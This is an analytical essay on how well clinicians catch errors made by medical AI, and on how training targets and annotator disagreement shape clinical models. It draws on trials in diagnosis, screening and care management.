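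Training physicians to evaluate AI output critically may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included such training (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2026). Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the gap on the other three was about twice as large as the overall gap.

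About 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect did not depend on requiring its use. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the course helped, only that physicians who took it were still affected.

A change to the screen did help in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a traffic light and a score for the advice on each case. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The score for the advice was the average of ratings from three language models from different families, so the physicians caught more errors largely because other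 models had flagged them. A hospital could do the same, but it would then want to know what the physician adds to the three models.

Explanations have been less useful. *AI Consilium (2026)*, a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations of the model's reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

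Some evidence suggests that clinicians do not blindly accept a model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real clinics. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians who had its help were evidently not copying its conclusions, but comparing notes cannot show how many of its errors they would have caught.

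*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* reports a randomised crossover trial in which automation bias did little harm because the model was rarely wrong. Its prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings with AI assistance, or 2.3 per cent. Accuracy fell with AI in 32 readings, and the researchers attributed 12 of these cases to a pathologist adopting the model's error. But a model this accurate also leaves little for a reviewer to improve. Even a pathologist who caught all 120 errors would have made the results worse overall if they had also wrongly overridden more than 2.3 per cent of the correct predictions.

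### Errors in drafted messages

Many clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a test by Biro and colleagues (2025) of how well doctors check such drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with it adequately, so the catch rate was 25 to 35 per cent. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe.

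In daily practice, clinicians may not use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication (2025)* examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4 per cent of drafts. The software also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, which added to what staff had to read. A Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations, which Shryock describes in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, found that drafts often create more editing work than they save. A doctor who discards a good draft loses a few minutes, and the patient isn't harmed, so a high f matters much less here than in diagnosis. The low catch rate matters more, because a busy doctor is most tempted to send a draft unread when it looks fine.

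### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor can catch a model's errors only if she could have done the task reasonably well herself. If she gets less practice because the model does the work, the share of the model's errors she catches may fall over the years without anyone noticing.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study covered only examinations done without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after. But each period lasted just three months and the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain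 some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

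The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. That would do little to help a hospital that intends to keep its software, since its doctors are in the same position as the Polish ones. The Norwegian result is less certain for beginners, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

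Airlines have dealt with the same problem for decades. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 article by clinicians and aviation experts, Ong, Merle and colleagues cite the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214. The pilots relied on an automatic throttle that they had set up wrongly and did not notice that the aircraft was too slow. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Like the EDPS, Ong and colleagues recommend testing how clinicians perform without AI. They also want clinicians to do a minimum amount of work without it and to practise on simulated cases in which it fails, and they suggest unannounced breaks from the software. If the software does find more adenomas, patients whose doctors practise without it get a worse examination, a drawback that the aviation comparison tends to hide.

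### Where people and software do better together

The strongest evidence for combining people and software comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to reading with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- or intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read. Detection rose and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

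The table adds two further results from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* and one from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 women or screens, with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (randomised trial) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea (prospective cohort) | 5.70 | 5.01 |
| PRAIM, Germany (study of 463,094 women in routine screening) | 6.7 | 5.7 |
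| Danish national programme | 8.2 | 7.0 |

Finding more cancers is not always good, since some would never have harmed the woman. Sánchez reports that MASAI also tracked interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and which the earlier round may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which was enough to show that AI was no worse on this measure. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Nobody knows yet whether screening with AI will reduce deaths.

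People on both sides of the dispute can cite MASAI. Radiologists working with AI succeeded in the trial, but about 90 per cent of examinations had one human reader instead of two. The trial had no group in which the software read alone, so it cannot show what the remaining radiologist added.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to answering that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist therefore seems to have added about 6 per cent to what the AI found, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It probably helped that the radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, so it could not sway them, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion from the start. A conference of readers discussed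 the examinations that either the radiologist or the AI had flagged.

Results are worse when the doctor has to work out a diagnosis from a complicated history. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than AI alone. Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily a doctor can check the output. A doctor can look again at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but has to reason through the whole case to check a diagnosis. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that people defer more when checking is hard, but no trial has tested it directly.

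In a JAMA essay covered by Medical Economics in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct it will probably make the results worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, in which humans and AI together did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. f measures this tendency, which seems to be strongest among experts.

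They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a stake in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The arithmetic supports their claim, but with a condition they give less weight. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong often in some groups of cases, and in those a doctor may do more good than harm. MASAI's division of labour follows this logic by giving the second reader to the women at highest risk.

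### The case against relying on clinicians

Several writers conclude that patients' safety should not depend on a clinician catching the model's errors. Their argument has four premises, which different writers stress to different degrees:

1. Clinicians miss too many errors, and better training won't change this enough.
2. Many errors are invisible to someone who sees one patient at a time.
3. Making the clinician the last check shifts responsibility to her from the people who built and bought the system.
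4. Other arrangements can keep patients at least as safe.

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025), a law article, relies most on the claim that clinicians miss too many errors. Price argues that they are poorly prepared to catch them and that standards have to allow for how much clinicians and their circumstances vary. Medical schools are beginning to teach the subject, but Price expects automation bias and rushed work to persist, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. The experiments mostly support him. Catch rates of roughly a quarter to a half recur in very different tasks, and trained physicians were still misled. But nearly all the experiments used planted errors, written cases or both, and the trial with the traffic light suggests that a better design can help clinicians catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss. Price's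 claim is sound for the software and screens that doctors have now, but less certain for ones designed with these results in mind.

The claim that some errors are invisible to clinicians applies however attentive they are. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis before anyone independent had tested it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out the rate of false alerts. Price gives a similar example of a model for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It did well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

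Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss intersectional harms, which fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Part of the problem is statistical. If a model is wrong for 10 per cent of older migrant women and 5 per cent of everyone else, a doctor who sees 12 such women a year can expect 1.2 errors among them instead of 0.6, which is too small a difference to notice. A hospital network with 1,200 such patients would expect 120 errors instead of 60, and would easily see the difference if it checked. But Abulibdeh and colleagues also draw on feminist theories of knowledge, in which what a reviewer recognises as harm depends on who she is, so more data would not be enough. They therefore want communities to own part of the governance, with the authority to suspend a harmful system.

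*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) mainly addresses the claim about responsibility. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy and further treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient. If she overrides it and the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and she may be liable for the delay.

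Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement makes clinicians the final guarantors of systems that others designed. Manufacturers have an incentive to keep it that way. Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises such companies, says in *Clinician in the AI Loop* that some use the clinician to move risk out of the product and keep it in a lower regulatory class. A clinician's review may still be useful, but given this incentive, a developer's assurance that "a doctor checks every output" should count for little unless the developer has measured which errors the doctor catches.

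These writers agree on much of the problem but not on the remedy. For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, he says that explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking that it is accurate. A hospital that wants a clinician to do both should tell her so and give her the means for each. In the longer term, Price wants developers to test how systems perform with little or no help from clinicians, so that they can be used safely where expertise is scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues would keep people much more involved. They propose treating AI output as one contribution to a clinical discussion, and making the institutions that design and deploy AI legally liable.

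### Liability for accepting or overriding an output

The law affects how often doctors override a model, because doctors try to avoid mistakes they expect to be blamed for. In 2019, Price and two colleagues set out the possibilities under American malpractice law, as HealthExec reported. A physician is at greater legal risk if she rejects an AI recommendation that follows established guidelines and the patient is harmed. She is also at risk if she follows an AI recommendation for a non-standard treatment that turns out badly. In both cases, following normal medical practice is safest for her.

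Pressure to follow customary practice protects patients from a model's more unusual suggestions, but it also removes much of the benefit of a model that is right when customary practice is wrong. As using AI becomes customary, the pressure may reverse, and rejecting a correct output may count as ignoring available information. Sánchez thinks clinicians could already face a legal claim whether they accept or reject a model's output.

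In the thyroid case, the patient bears most of the harm from a needless biopsy and is unlikely to sue, but if the doctor wrongly overrides the tool, the record will include its warning. A cautious doctor will therefore accept doubtful warnings, which lowers both f and c. When the model's result is reassuring, the same caution may lead her to order extra tests, though Sánchez notes that nobody has measured whether AI increases defensive medicine.

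In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Daniel Sokol says that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an output, and to give a reason other than that the software produced it. These records would help a hospital interpret its override rate, but keeping them would add work to every decision.

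### The argument from fundamental rights

Some European legal scholars argue that accuracy alone should not determine whether medical AI needs human control. They cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first article protects human dignity. In their view, this means medical AI must not treat people as mere objects, so a person has to assess its decisions before anyone acts on them. The Charter also requires a patient's free and informed consent to treatment, so they argue that the patient has the last word and that someone must explain to her in plain terms how the software works. EU data protection law also supports their position, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. They conclude that AI may support medical decisions but not make them.

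The experiments above cannot refute this argument, because it does not claim that humans make fewer errors. Its proponents would want a person to decide even if the model were perfect. The experiments do raise the question of what that person has to do. A doctor who signs off a hundred outputs without reading them does nothing for the patients' dignity. The argument therefore has to require that doctors engage with each case, and hospitals may not have the time and staff for that.

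The same scholars also argue that the right to life obliges the state to ensure that care meets the current professional standard. Once a model is part of that standard, which they expect soon for medical images, the state may have to require its use and make it available to everyone. If doctors who check the model make its results worse, the state's duties would conflict, because it would owe patients both the model's more accurate reading and a human assessment that reduces that accuracy.

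Price's distinction between roles offers a partial solution. A doctor can explain a scan result to a patient, ask what matters to her and decide with her what to do, without reading the scan again. That would respect her dignity and her right to consent, and leave checking scans to whoever does it best. It would not satisfy someone who believes that a human must assess each output before it has any effect. But the right to consent belongs to the patient, and it is not obvious why she should not be allowed to let a machine read her X-ray if a person will discuss the result with her.

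### Autonomous reading with sampled audits

A hospital could let software handle some cases alone and have people check a sample. A product from the company Oxipit reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the worklist, and radiologists read the rest. Hardian Health, which has Oxipit as a client, says that the tool is certified in Class IIb, one of the EU's higher risk classes for medical devices, and that a person regularly audits a sample of its reports.

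If the software clears only films that it rates as normal with very high confidence, very few of those clearances will be wrong. A radiologist who read all the cleared films would mostly find nothing or recall healthy people, so her time is better spent on the films the software cannot clear.

The audit has to be large enough, though. Suppose a hospital lets the software report 50,000 films a year as normal. If auditors reread 3,000 of them at random and find no missed abnormality, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the software misses an abnormality in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these films. The audit takes 6 per cent of the original work, but the software could still miss up to 50 abnormalities a year. The calculation also assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they spot only 70 per cent of abnormalities, they need to reread about 4,300 films for the same assurance. If an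 ethnic minority makes up 2 per cent of the patients, only about 60 of the 3,000 films will be theirs, too few to rule out a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent in that group. A hospital would have to sample small groups more heavily to deal with the harms that concern Abulibdeh and colleagues.

Price also favours spot checks of random samples once a product is in use. But in a later article, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, he observes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that health systems have no obvious way to share the ones they find. Normal reporting rules usually don't cover worse results for a particular group. The case against relying on clinicians assumes that audits can replace their checks, and for now this is its weakest premise because such audits are poorly developed. A hospital that stops reviewing individual outputs before it has a working audit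 loses an unreliable check without replacing it.

### Where there is no clinician

Some places have no specialist to check a model's answers. Price gives the example of a tool that could do part of an ophthalmologist's work. If an ophthalmologist must confirm its answers, the tool is useless to the people who need it most. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that in low-income and middle-income countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients, oversight that depends on constant human availability is structurally unrealistic and may be a source of risk.

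Sánchez cites a trial of autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 900 people with diabetes, the system worked without a specialist and had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. In a rural clinic with 1,000 diabetic patients, of whom 100 have the disease, it would find 87 of them, miss 13, and wrongly refer 84 people without it. An ophthalmologist who reviewed the images might improve on that. But if the rules require an ophthalmologist and none is available, the clinic will miss all 100, and the system's 13 misses should be compared with that number.

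The example assumes that the system works as well in the clinic as it did in the trial. Sánchez points out that developers mostly train models on data from patients at large hospitals in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, and his search found no eligible study of how clinicians in Latin America work with AI. The places with the fewest specialists also tend to be the least able to notice when a model fails. A correct referral helps only if somebody can treat the patient, so the 84 wrong referrals could use up appointments that the 87 sick patients need.

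Requiring a clinician to confirm every output is hard to defend where it would leave patients without care, but somebody still has to check the system. A health ministry or regulator could test it on local patients before clinics use it, and pay a specialist elsewhere to audit a sample of images each month. One ophthalmologist could cover many clinics that way. If she found that the system was missing cases in one region, she could do little herself beyond having clinics there stop using it, because the cause might lie in the images the company trained it on.

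## Human control over training data, targets and labels

If a model's errors come from its training, the people who train it have to correct them. They choose the target, the labels and the patients whose data the model learns from, and each choice affects everyone the model will later assess.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Care management programmes in American health systems give patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so software ranks the candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

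The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use the patient's race. The hospital automatically put forward everyone whose score was above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider the programme.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of obstacles to getting care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore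 ranks a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase is the study's best-known result, and it came from the simulation rather than from a trained model. The researchers also trained three models in the same way, each on a different target, to see what a model could achieve.

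| Target | Black patients in the top 3% of scores (per cent) | Share of all costs in that group (per cent) | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Training the model to predict health instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest. But the patients ranked highest by the health model accounted for less of the total cost, so an insurer that runs the programme to save money might object. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes mainly prevent acute crises, which makes avoidable cost a reasonable target even for the insurer.

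The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to replace the target with an index of health and cost, and kept the rest of the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

The study also suggests that the doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If places had gone at random to patients with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent, so a new target would have done far more than the doctors did. Administrative rules as well as the doctors' judgement affected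 who enrolled.

### What researchers have found since

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they released synthetic data that imitate them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converting the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient has. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, but it was 0.78 too low for the sickest third and up to 0.72 too high for healthier groups. About half of the Black patients' records fell in the sickest third, compared with a third of the White patients' records.

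Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their target. Switching the target from cost to health narrowed the gap between Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model had also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. The switch removed this gap, which a check on race alone would have missed. These numbers come from synthetic data and may differ for real patients.

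Sometimes cost is the only label a developer has to train on. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that adding a measurement can then make a model worse at predicting medical need, although the usual advice is to include every available measurement. Let Y be medical need, the outcome that matters, and Y′ be cost, its proxy. The developer is considering adding Z to the measurements X that the model already uses. Suppose that among patients with the same X, a higher Z goes with a higher Y′ but a lower Y, or the reverse. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error for Y.

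For example, suppose two patients have the same recorded illnesses, but one had higher medical bills last year. She will probably have higher bills next year too, perhaps because she lives near a clinic, but she is not necessarily sicker. In the synthetic data, a cost model without past costs and demographic details identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases than a model with all 150 variables, for every size of programme. A programme using the smaller model would also have enrolled more Black patients. When Y is missing from the training data, a developer cannot check the condition from those data alone, so somebody who knows how patients come to receive care has to judge which way the relationship runs.

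A target can also be poorly chosen because it measures which patients are ill but not which ones can be helped. A comatose patient on a ventilator will cost a great deal but can gain little from a care coordinator. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Some clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while others switched to ranking them by how much the programme was predicted to help. The two rankings shared only 20.4 per cent of the patients in their top thirds. Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the 187.5 expected.

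There are reasons to doubt that reordering a list halved acute care. Only 31 per cent of the patients took up the help. Visits among them fell by 208.4 per 1,000 patient-months, which accounts for about 64 of the overall reduction of 92 if they were enrolled for as long as everyone else. The rest would have to come from patients the programme never engaged. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the authors work for Waymark, which provided the care. The idea is worth testing in a randomised trial.

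Spending is harder to avoid as a target when the model's purpose is to set payments. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, used data on 4.4 million people in Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans. They set fair spending targets for minority groups by constraining the model during training or adjusting its results afterwards, without worsening its overall fit.

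### Testing a target before training

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating models before deployment, sets three conditions for a measure of need that developers can use to check a model. The measure must not depend on the training label or on the data behind that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need and not just use of services. It must also come from outside the data that feed the model. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings would probably qualify for the care management algorithm, which learned from insurance claims.

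Even a sensible target may be recorded for only some patients. In the discharge example, the hospital knows whether patients came back within seven days only if doctors had sent them to a ward. If doctors discharge patients who breathe fast only when everything else looks excellent, fast breathing will seem less dangerous in the records than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies a related problem in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, from heart tracings. The apparent relationship between the tracing and the target can change depending on which patients have a recorded outcome. More data of the same kind would not help, so someone has to ask how patients got into the data.

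### How clinicians label cases, and how often they disagree

Annotation means attaching labels to training examples. Developers can take labels from hospital records, but staff made those records for other purposes. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* points out that hospitals choose billing codes partly to maximise payment, so the codes don't always describe the illness best. A patient with an undiagnosed disease may appear in the data as healthy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that such underdiagnosis comes from substandard care and barriers to access, so a model can learn to miss the same patients as doctors do.

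Clinicians can instead read the cases and label them. For *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Natural Language Processing for the Recognition of Syncope*, six physicians read emergency department records and marked whether each patient had fainted, which they took to be so if the record used the word "syncope" or described an episode that fitted the European guidelines. Each record was labelled by one physician, and none of the six helped to develop the algorithm. Written criteria like these reduce disagreement but do not eliminate it, so the researchers also measured how consistent the physicians were.

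The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two people with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each rater gave as many "yes" answers as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two doctors each judge whether 100 patients are ready to leave intensive care.

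| | Second doctor: ready | Second doctor: not ready |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: ready | 10 | 10 |
| First doctor: not ready | 10 | 70 |

The two doctors agree on 80 of the 100 patients, so p_o is 0.80. Each calls 20 patients ready, so by chance they would both say "ready" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent and both say "not ready" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. That makes p_e 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The 80 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most of it concerns patients who plainly had to stay. The second doctor would keep half of the 20 patients whom the first would discharge.

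Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each doctor had called 50 patients ready and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6. A developer should therefore look at the full table as well as kappa.

Low kappas are common in medicine. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites kappas of 0.34 for pathologists who classified breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists who diagnosed major depression and 0.085 for annotators who looked for pneumonia in X-ray reports. The first two are Fleiss' kappas, which can measure agreement among more than two raters.

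Developers who need one answer per case can take a majority vote or ask a senior colleague to decide. Either way, a case that split the panel six to five is usually used in training as if all eleven had agreed. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest asking annotators how confident they are, so that doubtful labels count less in training.

A model can save time by proposing labels for clinicians to correct. The review *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) recommends this as efficient, but the practice exposes annotators to automation bias. If they accept wrong proposals, as the radiologists in Dratsch's study often did, the errors enter the next model's training data, and also its test data if the same people label both. A developer can check for this bias by having annotators label some cases without seeing the proposals.

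### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues tested how disagreement among the clinicians who label training data affects the finished model. Eleven intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and oxygen level. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all eleven models on 2,600 cases from another intensive care dataset. Within the hour, half of these patients left the unit alive and half died.

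The models often disagreed. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, with a range from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower for patients about to be discharged (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.174) than for patients about to die (0.267). With five hours of readings per patient and a looser way of converting grades into outcomes, agreement rose to 0.579 on the deaths but only to 0.294 on the discharges. A hospital that trained its discharge model on one consultant's opinions could therefore get quite different advice than if it had used another consultant's.

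Some consultants applied clear but different rules. One gave the middle grade, C, to 22 of the 60 patients and E to one, while another gave C to two and E to six. A model could reproduce either consultant's grades fairly well, but the two models agreed with a kappa of only 0.27 on the new patients.

A majority vote didn't solve the problem. The model trained on the majority grade of all eleven consultants had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.254 on the new patients. When the researchers included only the consultants whose grades a model could best reproduce, the score rose to 0.438, higher than that of almost every individual consultant's model. They recommend checking how "learnable" each expert's labels are before combining them. But a consultant who graded every patient B would pass this check even though the labels would be useless, and one who noticed subtle exceptions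 might fail it.

The researchers also looked for a "super expert" whose judgement could settle disputes. The models that best reproduced their own consultant's grades did not reliably do best on new patients, and the researchers take this as evidence against such an expert. But the comparison is only an indirect test, because they did not know which consultants were senior.

Sixty cases across five grades is an average of twelve per grade, and few patients got an E. With so little data, a handful of labels can make models diverge widely, so the differences in the study are probably larger than they would be between models trained on thousands of cases. Most of the models were also poor. One recognised only 337 of the 1,300 discharges and 229 of the 1,300 deaths. More data would make the models more stable, but would not resolve disagreements between consultants about when a patient is fit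 to leave.

### Patients missing from the data

A model can also fail patients because its training data included too few people like them. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives the example of the Framingham score for heart disease, which worked well for white people of European descent but not for some other groups. SCORE2, a newer European score, performs worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

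Scarce data also makes such failures hard to find. Modenesi and colleagues examined predictions of death for 91,713 intensive care stays at 147 American hospitals. They could not compare Hispanic with White patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from too few hospitals. The only remedy was to collect more data, which is up to whoever assembles the dataset.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a method for deciding what data to collect. It trains a small network on less than a tenth of the data and estimates how many examples the network needs to learn each group. Developers should collect more cases from one group alone if it is harder to learn because its patients are more varied, but a balanced sample is enough if the group is only scarce in the data. On chest X-rays, following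 this guidance reduced the difference in AUC between groups by 29 to 96.5 per cent, depending on the finding.

AEquity can also help developers choose a target. Using 1,024 patients from the care management data, Gulamali and colleagues found that "high cost" picked out different kinds of Black and White patients, while "many chronic conditions" did not. A developer could have run this check before training. But the researchers tested AEquity on existing public datasets, from which they could draw more patients whenever they needed them. A hospital with 60 patients from a minority group may have no more patients to add.

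Adding more patients to the training data will not correct a faulty measurement. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have given systematically biased readings across racial groups. A model trained on these readings would inherit the bias.

### Active learning

Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers want them to label the cases that will improve the model most. In active learning, developers use the model's predictions to help choose those cases. They train the model on a small labelled set and run it on a large pool of unlabelled cases. Clinicians label the cases with the least certain predictions, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough.

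A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the probability the model gives to answer k. With two possible answers, entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. At 90 and 10 per cent it is 0.47 bits, and at 98 and 2 per cent it is 0.14 bits. Clinicians label the cases with the highest entropy first.

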